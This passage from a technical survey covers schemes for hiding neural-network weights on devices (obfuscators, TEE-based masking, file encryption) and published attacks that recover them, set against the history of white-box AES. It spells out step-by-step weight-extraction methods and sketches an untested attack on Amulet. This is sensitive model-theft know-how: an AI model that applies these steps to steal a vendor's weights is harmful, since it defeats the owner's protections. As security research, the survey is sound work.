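Existing tools use less demanding methods. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) is designed to protect models inside phone apps, which usually carry the model as a separate file. An attacker can unpack the app, find this file and convert it to a format that lets her study or retrain the model. The tool works on models in TensorFlow Lite, a format widely used on phones, and changes both the file and the software library that runs it.

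The tool gives every layer a random name, so a convolution layer is no longer labeled "Conv2D". It moves each layer's weights from the model file into that layer's compiled code. It also writes false output sizes into the file and adds false connections and layers, which the modified library ignores when computing the answer.

In tests on ten models, the outputs did not change. Running time rose by about 1% and peak memory by about 20%. The model files shrank to a few kilobytes, but the library grew by 9 to 126 MB, so their combined size increased by 3 to 60 MB.

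This defence targets people who read model files with automatic tools. It does little against someone with a debugger, because the disguised layer still multiplies its input by the original weights. *DynaMO* (2024), which describes a successor to this tool, reports that attackers could still extract information by watching the obfuscated models run. The successor therefore links the obfuscated layers to one another. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that DynaMO transforms linear operations at the start, computes with the transformed values and restores the result at the end. This amounts to using cancelling maps, and the paper notes that it protects only the linear operations.

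### Compiling the model into code

Other tools do without a model file, so an attacker who searches the app for one finds none. *Model-less Is the Best Model* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2024) presents CustomDLCoder, which traces the library code that a model uses, extracts the parts that do the calculations and assembles them into a C++ program for that one model.

This protection speeds up the program, which no longer has to read and interpret a file. In tests on 11 models, the program ran 21.8% faster on one type of processor and 24.3% faster on another, and used 68.8% and 36.0% less memory, respectively. But it computes the same outputs as before, so it must still contain the same weights as data. Zhou and colleagues suggest hiding what remains with ordinary code obfuscation.

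Compiled networks respond badly to that treatment. Zhong, Wu and colleagues, in *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks*, a conference paper from 2025, list the reasons:

- The compiler usually gives each major operation its own function, so an attacker can study the operations one by one.
- The program follows almost the same path for every input, so one run with random data shows her nearly all of it.
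- The calculations use floating-point numbers, while most arithmetic disguises work only on integers.
- Each layer repeats one short calculation in nested loops, so she can work out a single output and infer the rest.

They recovered 98.5% of the operations from six networks that four general obfuscators had processed. Their own tool, NeuroShield, merges operations, inserts fake ones and changes the order of calculation. It cut the recovery rate to 3.03% for image models and 47.18% for language models, and slowed the programs by 7.8% to 36.1%. Recovery here means identifying an operation's type and dimensions, so these rates measure how well the tool hides a network's architecture, which may be public anyway, and not how well it hides the weights.

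Hu and colleagues extended arithmetic disguises to floating-point numbers. For whole numbers, a program can replace a + b with

(a OR b) + (a AND b)

where OR and AND work on each bit separately. With 6 and 3, which are 110 and 011 in binary, OR gives 7 and AND gives 2, and the sum is still 9. The tool generates much longer expressions of this kind at random and solves for coefficients that make them equal to the original. A floating-point number stores its sign, scale and digits in separate fields, so bitwise operations on it would produce nonsense. The tool therefore converts each number to an integer of 2,240 bits, wide enough to represent it exactly, and converts the result back at the end. All outputs matched those of the original models.

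This method disguises the formula, whereas a cipher encoding changes the values a program handles. In Hu and colleagues' worked example, the program loads two ordinary floating-point numbers and ends with an ordinary floating-point sum, so an attacker who records values can read all three. The method cut the recovery rate to 4.51%, but it made programs about 62 times slower on average when applied to every floating-point operation.

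### Masked weights with a small secret in hardware

The system most like the encoded cipher tables is *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which also relies on hardware. It keeps a small set of secrets in a trusted execution environment (TEE), while an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) does nearly all the work on disguised weights. Its threat model allows the attacker to control everything on the device except the TEE and to submit as many inputs as she likes. It excludes attacks that learn about the model through its answers alone.

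The device downloads the encrypted model. The TEE decrypts it, multiplies the weights by secret random matrices and places the result in ordinary memory. To answer a query, the TEE masks the input, the GPU runs the whole network outside the TEE, and the TEE unmasks the output.

If a linear layer turns an input X into X·W, the GPU receives P·X·Q₀ as the input and Q₀⁻¹·W·Q₁ as the weights. It multiplies them and gets

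P·X·Q₀·Q₀⁻¹·W·Q₁ = P·(X·W)·Q₁

Q₀ cancels out, and the weights of the next layer begin with Q₁⁻¹. Each of these matrices mixes all the numbers in a layer, whereas each encoding in the 2002 cipher covers only four bits.

The original masks cannot pass through ReLU, so the GPU has to replace them first. It multiplies the masked values by matrices that the TEE has prepared. This turns each value into a block of copies, each scaled by a different secret positive number, and shuffles the rows and columns. For example, with the factors 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the value 4 becomes 2, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.2, while −1 becomes four negative numbers. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. More matrix multiplications then shrink the blocks back to single values and restore the original masks. Amulet stays within the limit derived above because only shuffled and positively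 scaled values reach ReLU.

Mao and colleagues give a proof that the attacker learns nothing about the weights, or about the values entering a nonlinear layer. The second claim is too strong for ReLU. The secret factors are all positive, so the attacker can find the proportion of original values that are positive by counting the positive numbers in the enlarged blocks. This proportion does not directly reveal a weight, but the attacker could not learn it from the model's answers alone.

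Most parts of the system have a counterpart in the cipher design:

| | White-box AES | Amulet |
|---|---|---|
| Map between steps | Rearrangement of 16 nibble values, plus a mixing bijection | Invertible matrix over a whole layer, exchanged for shuffles and scalings at ReLU |
| Protection at the two ends | External encodings, fixed when the vendor generates the program | Masks that the TEE applies and removes, with fresh random numbers for each query |
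| Source of random numbers at run time | None | The TEE |
| Accuracy | Exact | Small rounding errors |
| Size | About 32,500 times the key | 1.3 to 3 times the model, for five image networks |

The TEE solves two problems that designers of software-only ciphers could not. It removes the output mask where the attacker cannot see it, and it supplies random numbers that she cannot set to zero. The protection therefore depends on the chip's isolation.

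On a laptop with an Intel TEE, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long per query as the unprotected model on the same GPU. It was eight to nine times faster than running everything inside the TEE. Much of the gain comes from crossing the TEE's boundary only twice per query. Slalom, an earlier system that returns to the TEE for every nonlinear step, ran one image network 14 times slower than the unprotected version. Amulet's TEE also has to prepare fresh masks for each query, which takes about 0.7 seconds for the smallest version of the language model GPT-2, but it can do this while the device is idle.

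The largest model in the tests was GPT-2-xl, which is tiny by current standards. Rounding errors on that model reached 0.017 until the researchers added a step that rescales the final values. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) also divides the work between a TEE and a GPU, and it too describes keeping runtime overhead low as a key challenge.

### Encrypted files and the proposal to add white-box encodings

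Encrypting the model file takes much less computation, but it protects against a different attacker. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends a popular file format for language models so that each weight matrix has its own encryption key. A master key protects these keys, and a server can check the customer's licence before releasing the master key. The researchers assume an attacker who has the whole file but none of the keys. A paying customer's program, however, decrypts the weights to use them. If she runs it on an ordinary processor under a debugger, she can copy the weights from memory.

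Encrypting fewer weights makes decryption faster but does not change this. In *TT-SEAL*, Min, Jeon and Lee (2026) encrypted between 4.89% and 15.92% of the parameters in three compressed image networks. On one of them, decryption fell from 58% of the response time to 2.76%. They report that this protected the networks as well as full encryption did, but they tested whether an attacker could use the exposed part to craft misleading inputs, not whether she could read decrypted weights.

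In a short conference paper from December 2025, *On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption*, Bang and Lee propose adding white-box methods at this weak point. The system they built encrypts only the most important layers of an image network. The key stays in a trusted platform module (TPM), a component that can use a key without revealing it, so a copied file does not work on another device. With two layers encrypted, loading the model and running it for the first time on a small Raspberry Pi computer took 127 milliseconds instead of 100, and later runs were no slower.

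The program decrypts one layer at a time and wipes the temporary copy, but the researchers acknowledge that an attacker with full control of the running device can still read the decrypted weights. They suggest applying secret internal encodings and "lightweight hiding techniques" to the protected layers, so that any weights the attacker captures are harder to reuse. They did not build or test this. They also acknowledge that white-box methods are known to be vulnerable to algebraic, side-channel and invasive attacks, and leave stronger constructions to future work.

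Encoded tables would take less space if they protected only a few layers. Bang and Lee tested ResNet-18, whose final layer has 512,000 weights in the usual version with 1,000 output classes. By the same arithmetic as before, that layer's product tables would take 131 MB alone, 524 MB with split additions, or 34 GB with full additions. The first two would fit on a phone, but the whole unprotected network takes less than 50 MB, and the tables would still leak the approximate size of each weight.

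As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a system that carries out the proposal. The closest work does the reverse and hides a cipher inside a network. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, examine versions of AES written as ReLU networks, following work that Gérault and others presented earlier in the year. These networks match the cipher exactly when every input is 0 or 1, but they also accept numbers in between, and Gérault and others showed that this exposes the first round key. Gérault and others proposed a transformation with a security proof, but Kim and Lee now report an attack that exploits floating-point arithmetic in a protected version. A lookup table does not allow such attacks, because it has no entry for an input of 0.5.

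## Attacks on hidden weights and how they compare with the cipher attacks

Researchers have had no neural network built from encoded tables to attack, so they have attacked simpler disguises. Most of these belong to systems that divide the work between a TEE and an ordinary GPU. Unlike Amulet, these systems usually return to the TEE after every large matrix multiplication. The GPU multiplies the input by disguised weights, and the TEE then corrects the result and applies the nonlinear function. The correction has to take far less work than the multiplication, or the TEE might as well do both. So designers have chosen simple disguises, such as shuffling the columns of a weight matrix or multiplying each column by a secret number.

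The attacker owns the device and sees everything outside the TEE. She wants a copy that works about as well as the original, so small errors in the weights don't matter. In most of these studies, the developer fine-tuned the hidden model from a public one, which the attacker also has.

### Matching hidden weights to a public model

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, broke disguises of this kind with an attack called ArrowMatch. It treats each column of a weight matrix as an arrow with a length and a direction. Fine-tuning usually turns the arrow only slightly. A secret scaling changes its length and a shuffle changes its position in the matrix, but neither changes its direction. The attacker can therefore compare each disguised column with every column of the public model. She measures the angle between two columns x and y by their cosine:

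cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (length of x × length of y)

The cosine is 1 if the columns point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

For example, suppose the public model has the columns (4, 3) and (1, −2), and fine-tuning changes them to (4.1, 2.9) and (1.1, −1.9). The TEE swaps them and multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 5. The attacker sees (5.5, −9.5) and (8.2, 5.8):

| Disguised column | Cosine with (4, 3) | Cosine with (1, −2) |
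|---|---|---|
| (5.5, −9.5) | −0.12 | 0.998 |
| (8.2, 5.8) | 0.9996 | −0.15 |

The cosines reveal the swap. The attacker then estimates the original lengths and adjusts them by training on answers from the protected model.

Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch on four language models, seven datasets and five disguises. They report that it recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy and that the copies performed about as well as if there had been no protection. In 2024, the designers of the GroupCover defence had already used the similarity between public and private weights to undo simple scaling. They also showed that if a scheme alters only a few important weights, the altered ones stand out when an attacker sorts all the weights by size.

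ArrowMatch closely resembles the frequency attack that Chow and colleagues found on their own AES design before they added mixing bijections. Both attacks compare a feature that survives the disguise with a public reference. The feature is the frequency of table entries in the AES attack and the direction of a column in ArrowMatch. The attacks are less alike in their references, because every AES program contains the same S-box, whereas the public model is only an approximate relative of the hidden one, and a model trained from scratch may have no public relative.

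### How ArrowCloak hid directions and lost them again

Wang and colleagues proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions as well. If w is a column of the original matrix, the GPU receives

p·w + q·v

in a shuffled position. The numbers p and q are secret and differ from column to column. The mask v is a secret combination of the matrix's own columns and is the same for all of them, so the TEE can correct the GPU's answer by multiplying the input by the single column v. By the designers' measurements, ArrowCloak resisted ArrowMatch 6.5 times better than the best earlier scheme and had 2.83 times less overhead than running the whole model in the TEE.

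They presented it in August 2025, and it remained unbroken for a year. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, then broke it by exploiting the shared mask. ArrowCloak pushes every column along the same line, and the attacker can find that line by looking at all the columns together. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, has four steps:

1. Subtract the average column from the disguised matrix and find the direction in which the columns vary most. A standard method, singular value decomposition, does this. The result is almost exactly the direction of v.
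2. Remove the part of every column, disguised or public, that lies along this direction.
3. Compare what remains by cosine and choose the one-to-one matching with the highest total.
4. For each matched pair, estimate p and the amount of mask, then subtract the mask and divide by p.

If v pointed along the third coordinate, step 2 would mean ignoring the third number in every column. Each column in these models has hundreds of numbers, so the attacker loses little by giving up one direction.

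The mask is easy to find because it is the sum of many columns, which makes it much larger than any one of them. In the three models Liu and colleagues measured, the estimate of its direction was off by at most 0.032 degrees. A smaller mask would be harder to find, but it would also leave the columns closer to their original directions, and ArrowMatch works when they are close.

Liu and colleagues attacked six models that classify text or images, outline objects in medical images, or generate pictures. They recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the hidden order. The three copied classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. The attack took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights, and needed neither training data nor answers from the protected model.

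The attack needs the right public model to match the columns. It recovered the whole order when it used the exact version of GPT-2 the developer had started from. It recovered only 0.09% when it used an independently trained version, and the resulting copy was right 51.83% of the time on a two-choice task. A developer who trains a model from scratch and keeps it private would therefore block this kind of matching, but not the first step, which uses only the disguised weights.

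The obvious repair is to use several masks, so that the columns move in many directions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, whose columns have at least 768 numbers. They also calculated how much arithmetic the TEE would need for its corrections, compared with doing all the protected multiplications itself:

| Number of masks | Hidden order recovered | Copy agrees with original | TEE's work, compared with no GPU |
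|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 masks, the copy is useless, but the GPU no longer saves the TEE any work. Designers of white-box ciphers face the same trade-off when they use wider encodings.

ArrowRevelio also broadly resembles the 2004 attack of Billet and colleagues, since both combine pieces that the designers had protected separately. Billet and colleagues combined 256 maps that shared one secret encoding, and ArrowRevelio combines hundreds of columns that share one mask. The mathematics differs, however, because Billet and colleagues solved exact equations over finite fields, while ArrowRevelio makes a statistical estimate and tolerates small errors.

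### A proof that pointed the wrong way

ArrowCloak's designers also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations modulo a fixed number when every equation is slightly wrong. Many modern encryption schemes depend on this problem. It is related to learning parity with noise, which masked ciphers rely on.

They based the argument on the relation

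public weights = disguised weights × secret matrix + small difference

where the small difference is the effect of fine-tuning. This looks like learning with errors, but the resemblance does not make it hard. To prove that ArrowCloak is as hard to break, its designers would have had to show how someone who can break ArrowCloak could use that ability to solve learning with errors. They only showed that ArrowCloak can be written in a similar form, and many easy problems can be too.

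Liu and colleagues found two further mistakes. The designers multiplied each matrix by a large number Δ before rounding it to integers, so the product of two matrices contains Δ² while the other terms contain only Δ, and the equation no longer holds. Learning with errors also requires random coefficients that are independent of the errors, but here both come from the same private weights. Chiang and others had published a separate objection to the argument in July 2026, but they did not present an attack.

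The experiments support this. The designers had checked whether the effect of fine-tuning was distributed like the errors in the hard problem. All 73 protected layers in BERT-base passed these checks, but ArrowRevelio still recovered the complete order. Karroumi's security estimate for his dual ciphers had failed for a similar reason, because the attacker didn't have to solve the problem the estimate was based on.

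### Seven schemes with four ingredients

In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the disguises in seven published schemes use only four operations. They shuffle columns, scale columns, change a few individual weights, or add a low-rank mask, meaning one built from a few secret columns, as in ArrowCloak. However a designer combines these operations, the result has the form

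(W + S + L)·D·Π

where W contains the original weights, S the few changed entries and L the low-rank mask. D scales the columns and Π shuffles them. Two shuffles in a row are just another shuffle, and the same is true of scalings, so stacking layers of these disguises adds little.

This exactly parallels Lepoint and colleagues' argument against Karroumi's design, in which a dual cipher and an encoding merged into a single encoding.

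Collapse, the attack on the general form, exploits the way some schemes replace their masks every few queries to prevent an attacker from collecting many observations of one mask. The weights underneath stay the same, so each replacement gives the attacker another view of them.

The attacker first has to match the columns in two views. She takes k columns from each view and calculates the rank of the combined set, which is the number of linearly independent columns. Suppose k is 32 and each mask is built from two secret columns. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, the rank is 32 + 2 + 2 = 36. If they share only 31, the combined set contains 33 different originals and the rank is 37. She swaps columns until the rank falls to 36, then uses the same test to match individual columns and add the remaining ones.

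With four aligned views, the attacker can find the masks and subtract them, because the masks' directions are the only ones that two separate groups of columns share. She then matches the columns to the public model, as in ArrowMatch, and looks for entries that differ unusually from it. These are probably the individually changed weights, so she replaces them with the public values. Finally, she trains the copy on a set of examples at most 1% the size of the original training set.

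The rank test resembles linear decoding analysis, which finds the shares of a masked cipher by checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution. Both rely on the attacker seeing the stored values almost exactly. With the noise of a physical measurement, nearly every set of columns would appear to have full rank.

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on four models with up to 1.54 billion weights. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy of the copies over ten combinations of model and task:

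| Scheme | Year | Disguise | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 2021 | Changes about 1% of the weights | Not tested |
| Soter | 2022 | Scaling | Not tested |
| NNSplitter | 2023 | Changes a tiny fraction of the weights | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | 2024 | Shuffle | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 2025 | Scaling | 90.5% |
| LoRO | 2025 | Low-rank mask | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 2025 | Scaling, low-rank mask and shuffle | 90.3% |
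| All four operations together | 2026 | General form | 90.0% |

With the same extra training, an attacker with the real weights would have reached 91.1%, and one with only the public model 62.5%. So the disguises gave almost no protection. Each result comes from a single run, but the differences are far too large for variation between runs to explain. Zhou and colleagues tested only the way each scheme transforms its weights, and some of the complete systems have other defences.

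All these attacks leave the TEE intact and use only what the designers chose to release. Without a TEE, the program would also have to contain the secret scalings, shuffles and masks, and an attacker with a debugger could look for them there. The results are therefore even stronger evidence against using the same disguises in software alone.

### Newer designs and their tests

Zhou and colleagues proposed a stronger scheme that also mixes columns together and rows together. Each column the attacker sees then combines several original columns, so it no longer has the direction of any of them. Against this scheme, Collapse produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.2%, about what the public model alone would give. But they did not adapt the attack, which assumes that columns are not mixed. They acknowledge this limitation and claim no general security. The tests of the cipher design WBSLT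 had the same limitation.

For one image model, the copy reached only 53.4%, compared with 68.4% for an attacker who ignored the disguised weights and started from the public model. A real attacker would do that instead, so results below this baseline show that the attack was unsuitable and should not count as extra security. The scheme's prototype is also slow. Like ArrowCloak, it took about 0.9 seconds for one of BERT-base's 12 blocks, and the GPU accounted for only about 5 milliseconds of that time.

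Zheng and colleagues designed a scheme called ConvShatter for image networks, which slide small blocks of weights, called kernels, across a picture. ConvShatter subtracts a secret combination of random kernels from each real one and releases the random kernels as well, along with decoys. The TEE knows the combination and adds the missing part back to the result. Zheng and colleagues tested it with older attacks and compared the copies' accuracy with that of an attacker who can only submit queries:

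| Defence | Accuracy of the copy, relative to a query-only attack |
|---|---|
| None | 2.60 |
| Magnitude | 2.44 |
| Soter | 2.25 |
| ShadowNet | 1.95 |
| GroupCover | 1.14 |
| ConvShatter | 0.56 |

The figure of 0.56 is again below what an attacker could get by ignoring the disguised weights. The paper also appears unfinished. The 16% reduction in overhead given in its abstract is followed by a note to replace the number with the real value.

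ConvShatter's more efficient version has a weakness like ArrowCloak's. It subtracts the same combination C from every kernel in a layer, so C cancels when the attacker subtracts one disguised kernel from another:

(W₁ − C) − (W₂ − C) = W₁ − W₂

An attacker could compare these differences with those in a public model, but she would first have to deal with the decoys and the shuffled order. Nobody is known to have tried this.

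Amulet appears to have a more serious problem. On its own, the masked product Q₀⁻¹·W·Q₁ that it releases for each layer could hide any weight matrix of the same size and rank, just as one key table of the 2002 cipher fits every key byte. But the GPU also needs matrices that exchange these masks before ReLU. In the formulas that Mao and colleagues give, one of them is

M = (Q⁻¹·π ⊗ R)·π′

Here π and π′ are secret shuffles and R is a small matrix of random positive numbers. The operation ⊗ replaces each entry of the first matrix with R multiplied by that entry.

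Suppose (1, 3) is a column of Q⁻¹ and (0.5, 0.2) is a column of R. Then M contains the column (0.5, 0.2, 1.5, 0.6), and π′ changes only that column's position. The third number is three times the first, and the fourth is three times the second, so the attacker learns that the hidden column is proportional to (1, 3). Repeating this for every column gives her Q⁻¹, except for the order and scale of its columns. If a layer lies between two ReLU steps, she can remove the masks on both sides and get the original weights, shuffled and multiplied by positive factors. ReLU commutes with exactly these changes, so the recovered layers would work without further matching.

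This follows from the published formulas, but it conflicts with Mao and colleagues' claim to have proved that the released model reveals nothing about the weights. No published attack uses it, and a test on the actual program is needed to show whether it releases M in this form. If it does, Amulet shares a weakness with the 2002 cipher, whose XOR tables reveal a great deal about encodings that the key tables hide perfectly.

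### Measuring one weight at a time

The second kind of attack takes measurements from a device while it computes, using the same method as attacks on ciphers. Correlation power analysis, a close relative of differential power analysis, tests guesses for a small secret against measurements of the current a chip draws. The secret can be a key byte or a weight. Batina and others showed this in 2019 on two small processors. They identified the nonlinear functions from their timing, counted layers and neurons by inspecting the traces, and recovered the weights by correlation. Later studies extracted information about networks from an Intel desktop processor and from AI hardware made by Nvidia and Google.

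Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) describe the attack in detail in *Make Shuffling Great Again*. They ran a network with layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons on an ARM Cortex-M4, a processor for small devices. The network's weights were random numbers between −2 and 2 with two decimal places, so each had 401 possible values. The attacker varies one input a, keeps the others fixed and records the chip's power consumption. For each guess w, she counts the 1s in the 32-bit representation of w·a, because the power consumption depends partly on this number. She then looks for the guess whose counts correlate best with the measurements.

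For example, if the input is 1, the weights 1.43 and 1.42 both give a product with 19 ones. If the input is 1.5, they give 12 and 11. It takes many measurements to tell such similar weights apart. Puškáč and colleagues found it easier to recover a weight's sign first, then its scale and then its digits, and a few hundred traces were enough.

Their defence changes the order of the multiplications within each neuron on every run, so the attacker doesn't know which part of a trace belongs to which weight. Earlier versions of this defence failed because of the shuffling itself. A standard shuffle repeatedly divides a random number and uses the remainder to choose the next swap. Ganesan and others showed that the division leaks its operands through power consumption, so an attacker can reconstruct the order.

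Puškáč and colleagues hide the remainder with a secret multiplier. Suppose r is 10 and n is 7, so dividing r by n leaves 3. The program multiplies r by a secret 3, adds a random multiple of 7, say 28, and divides the resulting 58 by 7, which leaves 2. It then multiplies 2 by 5, which cancels the secret 3 because 3 × 5 leaves 1 when divided by 7. The result is 10, which also leaves 3, but the program finds this remainder with additions and subtractions instead of a division. The attacker sees 58 and 2 in the division and learns nothing useful from them.

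With this shuffle, 50,000 traces did not reveal the weight, although its sign still leaked. Inference took 4% to 10% longer than without protection. The test network was tiny, and only the designers have tested the defence. Masking, the other defence borrowed from ciphers, adds more overhead. One hardware version that masked a whole network took 3.5 times as long and needed 5.9 times the chip area. An attack that used heat to increase the leakage broke a later, more efficient version.

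All these results come from physical measurements. They matter for a chip whose memory the attacker cannot read, and they might also matter for a TEE, since the studies of ArrowCloak and its relatives assume that no one physically attacks the TEE. They have little bearing on a program on a laptop, where the attacker can use a debugger to read unprotected weights and the order of a shuffle directly from memory. DCA would be the software counterpart, but no published study seems to have used it to recover encoded weights. *DynaMO* provides the nearest evidence, reporting leaks from running models.

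### Rebuilding a model from its code

The third kind of attack recovers a network from the compiled program that runs it. Decompilers such as DnD (2022) and BTD (2023) identify the functions that perform each operation, recover the operation's type and dimensions, and reconstruct how the operations connect. The attacker can then export the model to a standard format and retrain it.

Decompiling a model corresponds to the reverse engineering that precedes an algebraic attack on a white-box cipher, as in the break of the 2017 WhibOx winner. Specialised obfuscators such as NeuroShield make decompilation harder, but they mostly hide the model's structure. If the weights are stored unchanged, there are no encodings to remove, so decompilation only loosely resembles key extraction.

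Many attackers don't need a decompiler, because phone apps often contain the model as an ordinary file. A large-scale 2021 study by Sun and others examined insufficient model protection in mobile apps. In 2024, Nayan and others reviewed methods for extracting models from devices and described a gap between research and practice.

### Defences without a published break

Several of these defences have no known break as of October 2026:

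| Defence | Public since | Tests by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| GroupCover | 2024 | Zheng and colleagues, using older attacks; copies were 14% more accurate than from queries alone |
| Protected shuffle of Puškáč and colleagues | January 2025 | None known |
| NeuroShield | 2025 | None known |
| Amulet | December 2025 | None known |
| ConvShatter | January 2026 | None known |
| Mixed rows and columns, by Zhou and colleagues | September 2026 | None known |

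The outside test of GroupCover is weak evidence because Zheng and colleagues reused attacks from GroupCover's designers. The other defences have been public for less than two years, which is how long the first white-box AES design lasted before Billet and colleagues broke it. ArrowCloak would also have been in this table until August 2026.

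## Where the comparison between keys and weights holds and where it fails

Someone who doubts that software can hide a model's weights can argue from the history of white-box ciphers:

1. A person who attacks a shipped model has the same powers as a person who attacks a white-box cipher.
2. Developers hide weights as designers hid keys, with secret maps that cancel inside the program.
3. Experts broke these defences in ciphers.
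4. So experts will probably break them in neural networks too.

The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, that no difference between a key and a set of weights rescues the defender.

### How well the premises hold

An attacker can read and change every value in a model running on an ordinary processor, as white-box cryptography assumes, but she can't do this inside a TEE, where many recent schemes keep their secrets. The comparison also depends on who the attacker is. Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* that film vendors defend against their own customers, while a payment app defends its owner against malware. A password may help protect the payment app's owner, but it can't stop a customer from copying a model, because she knows the password.

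The defences are only partly alike. A cipher designer can apply any rearrangement of values between two tables, but a developer whose network uses ReLU can apply only shuffles and positive scalings. Encoded tables would remove this limit but take up an impractical amount of storage. Bringer, Chabanne and Guiga (2020) had already applied the cipher precedent to networks in *Premium Access to Convolutional Neural Networks*. Two of them had helped to design the 2006 AES variant that other researchers broke in 2010. The three noted that protection can enlarge a cipher's code 16,000-fold, from under 1 KB to over 16 MB, and ruled out such growth for a network on a phone.

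The disguises that developers can practically use for weights are therefore weaker than the encodings that failed in ciphers, which strengthens the argument that they will fail too. But the algebraic attacks on those ciphers depend on exact arithmetic, so they don't apply directly to weights.

Experts have broken the published designs that protect a standard cipher in software alone. Attackers extracted keys from all eleven designs in Shi and colleagues' survey and, according to Alpirez Bock and colleagues, from all 121 programs in the 2017 and 2019 contests. But these breaks are far from independent. Most of the algebraic attacks exploit small secret maps around a thin round, and Karroumi's design was the 2002 design in another form. DCA, fault analysis and linear decoding are single techniques that each defeated many programs. A strict count gives perhaps four separate failures.

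Laplace's rule of succession shows roughly how much the number of failures matters. With no prior knowledge, the chance of another failure after n failures in n trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 99% for 121 failures, 92% for eleven and 83% for four. The rule also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, which is disputed for weights.

### An approximate copy is enough

One wrong bit in an AES key makes every decrypted block useless, whereas a network with thousands of slightly wrong weights may still give nearly the same answers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases in a simulated power-analysis attack. The attacker cannot read memory. She learns only how many bits of a running sum are 1, or how many change from one step to the next, but her measurements have no noise.

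| Target | Size of the secret | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES, exact key | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Image network with 8 layers, equally accurate copy | 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, equally accurate copy | 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, equally accurate copy | 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

Recovering exact weights could take more than 150,000 runs even for a simple network. An approximate copy takes far fewer because many errors disappear as the network runs. If the right and wrong values are both negative, ReLU turns both into zero. Rounding removes other errors. A 16-bit floating-point format has no number between 8 and 8.0078125, so adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 gives 8.

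The same rounding also makes weights harder to extract than a key, since different guesses often predict the same sum. Deeper layers also give the attacker less varied values to compare, because a network discards detail from layer to layer, whereas a cipher scrambles its data more with every round. With realistic noise, even the first layer of one network took more than ten million runs to extract.

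These obstacles matter less to an attacker with a debugger. She can write any numbers into the input of layer 20 and start its running sum at zero. The tolerance for errors still helps her, and so do partial results. Qaiss and colleagues found that an attacker who recovers only the early layers can keep them and retrain the rest with less data than training from scratch would take.

Many thieves also start with a good approximation of the weights, because the developer fine-tuned a public model. ArrowMatch exploits this similarity to the public model, which has no equivalent for AES keys.

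### Stolen weights keep their value

Replacing a leaked key protects future films, but stolen model weights remain useful after the vendor replaces them. Like a film, and unlike a key, the weights are valuable in themselves. The vendor can train a better model and refuse to support the old one, but the stolen copy will still work offline.

A scheme for hiding weights therefore has to last as long as the model is worth stealing, while a scheme for hiding keys has to last only until the keys are next replaced. An attack on a weight scheme found three years after release would expose every copy on customers' machines, and the vendor cannot recall the copies that attackers have saved.

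### What inputs and outputs reveal

Even if a scheme hid the weights perfectly, an attacker could still use the model as a black box, choosing inputs and observing outputs. An AES key would be safe against an attacker with only this access, but developers optimise neural networks for accuracy, not secrecy. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) shows that inputs and outputs can reveal a network's weights, and it lists obfuscated models among the cases its attack covers.

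The attack exploits the corner in ReLU, where a neuron switches on. Consider a small network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ + 5x₂ − 4) + 4·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1)

The attacker changes the inputs gradually until the slope of the output jumps. This happens at (2, 0), for example, because 2·2 + 5·0 − 4 = 0. She takes a small step to each side, adds the two outputs and subtracts twice the output at the point itself. She does this for each input:

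f(2.1, 0) + f(1.9, 0) − 2·f(2, 0) = 13.0 + 11.6 − 24.0 = 0.6

f(2, 0.1) + f(2, −0.1) − 2·f(2, 0) = 13.9 + 11.6 − 24.0 = 1.5

The other neuron is linear near this point, so its contribution cancels. The results are in the ratio 2 to 5, the same ratio as the weights of the neuron that switched on. A step along both inputs at once gives 2.1, which is 0.6 + 1.5, so the two weights have the same sign. The attacker finds the other neurons the same way, works out which side of its corner each one is active on, and moves on to the next layer.

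Carlini and colleagues extracted a network with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. The researchers assumed the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input and receives the full numerical output. They also assumed the network uses 64-bit arithmetic.

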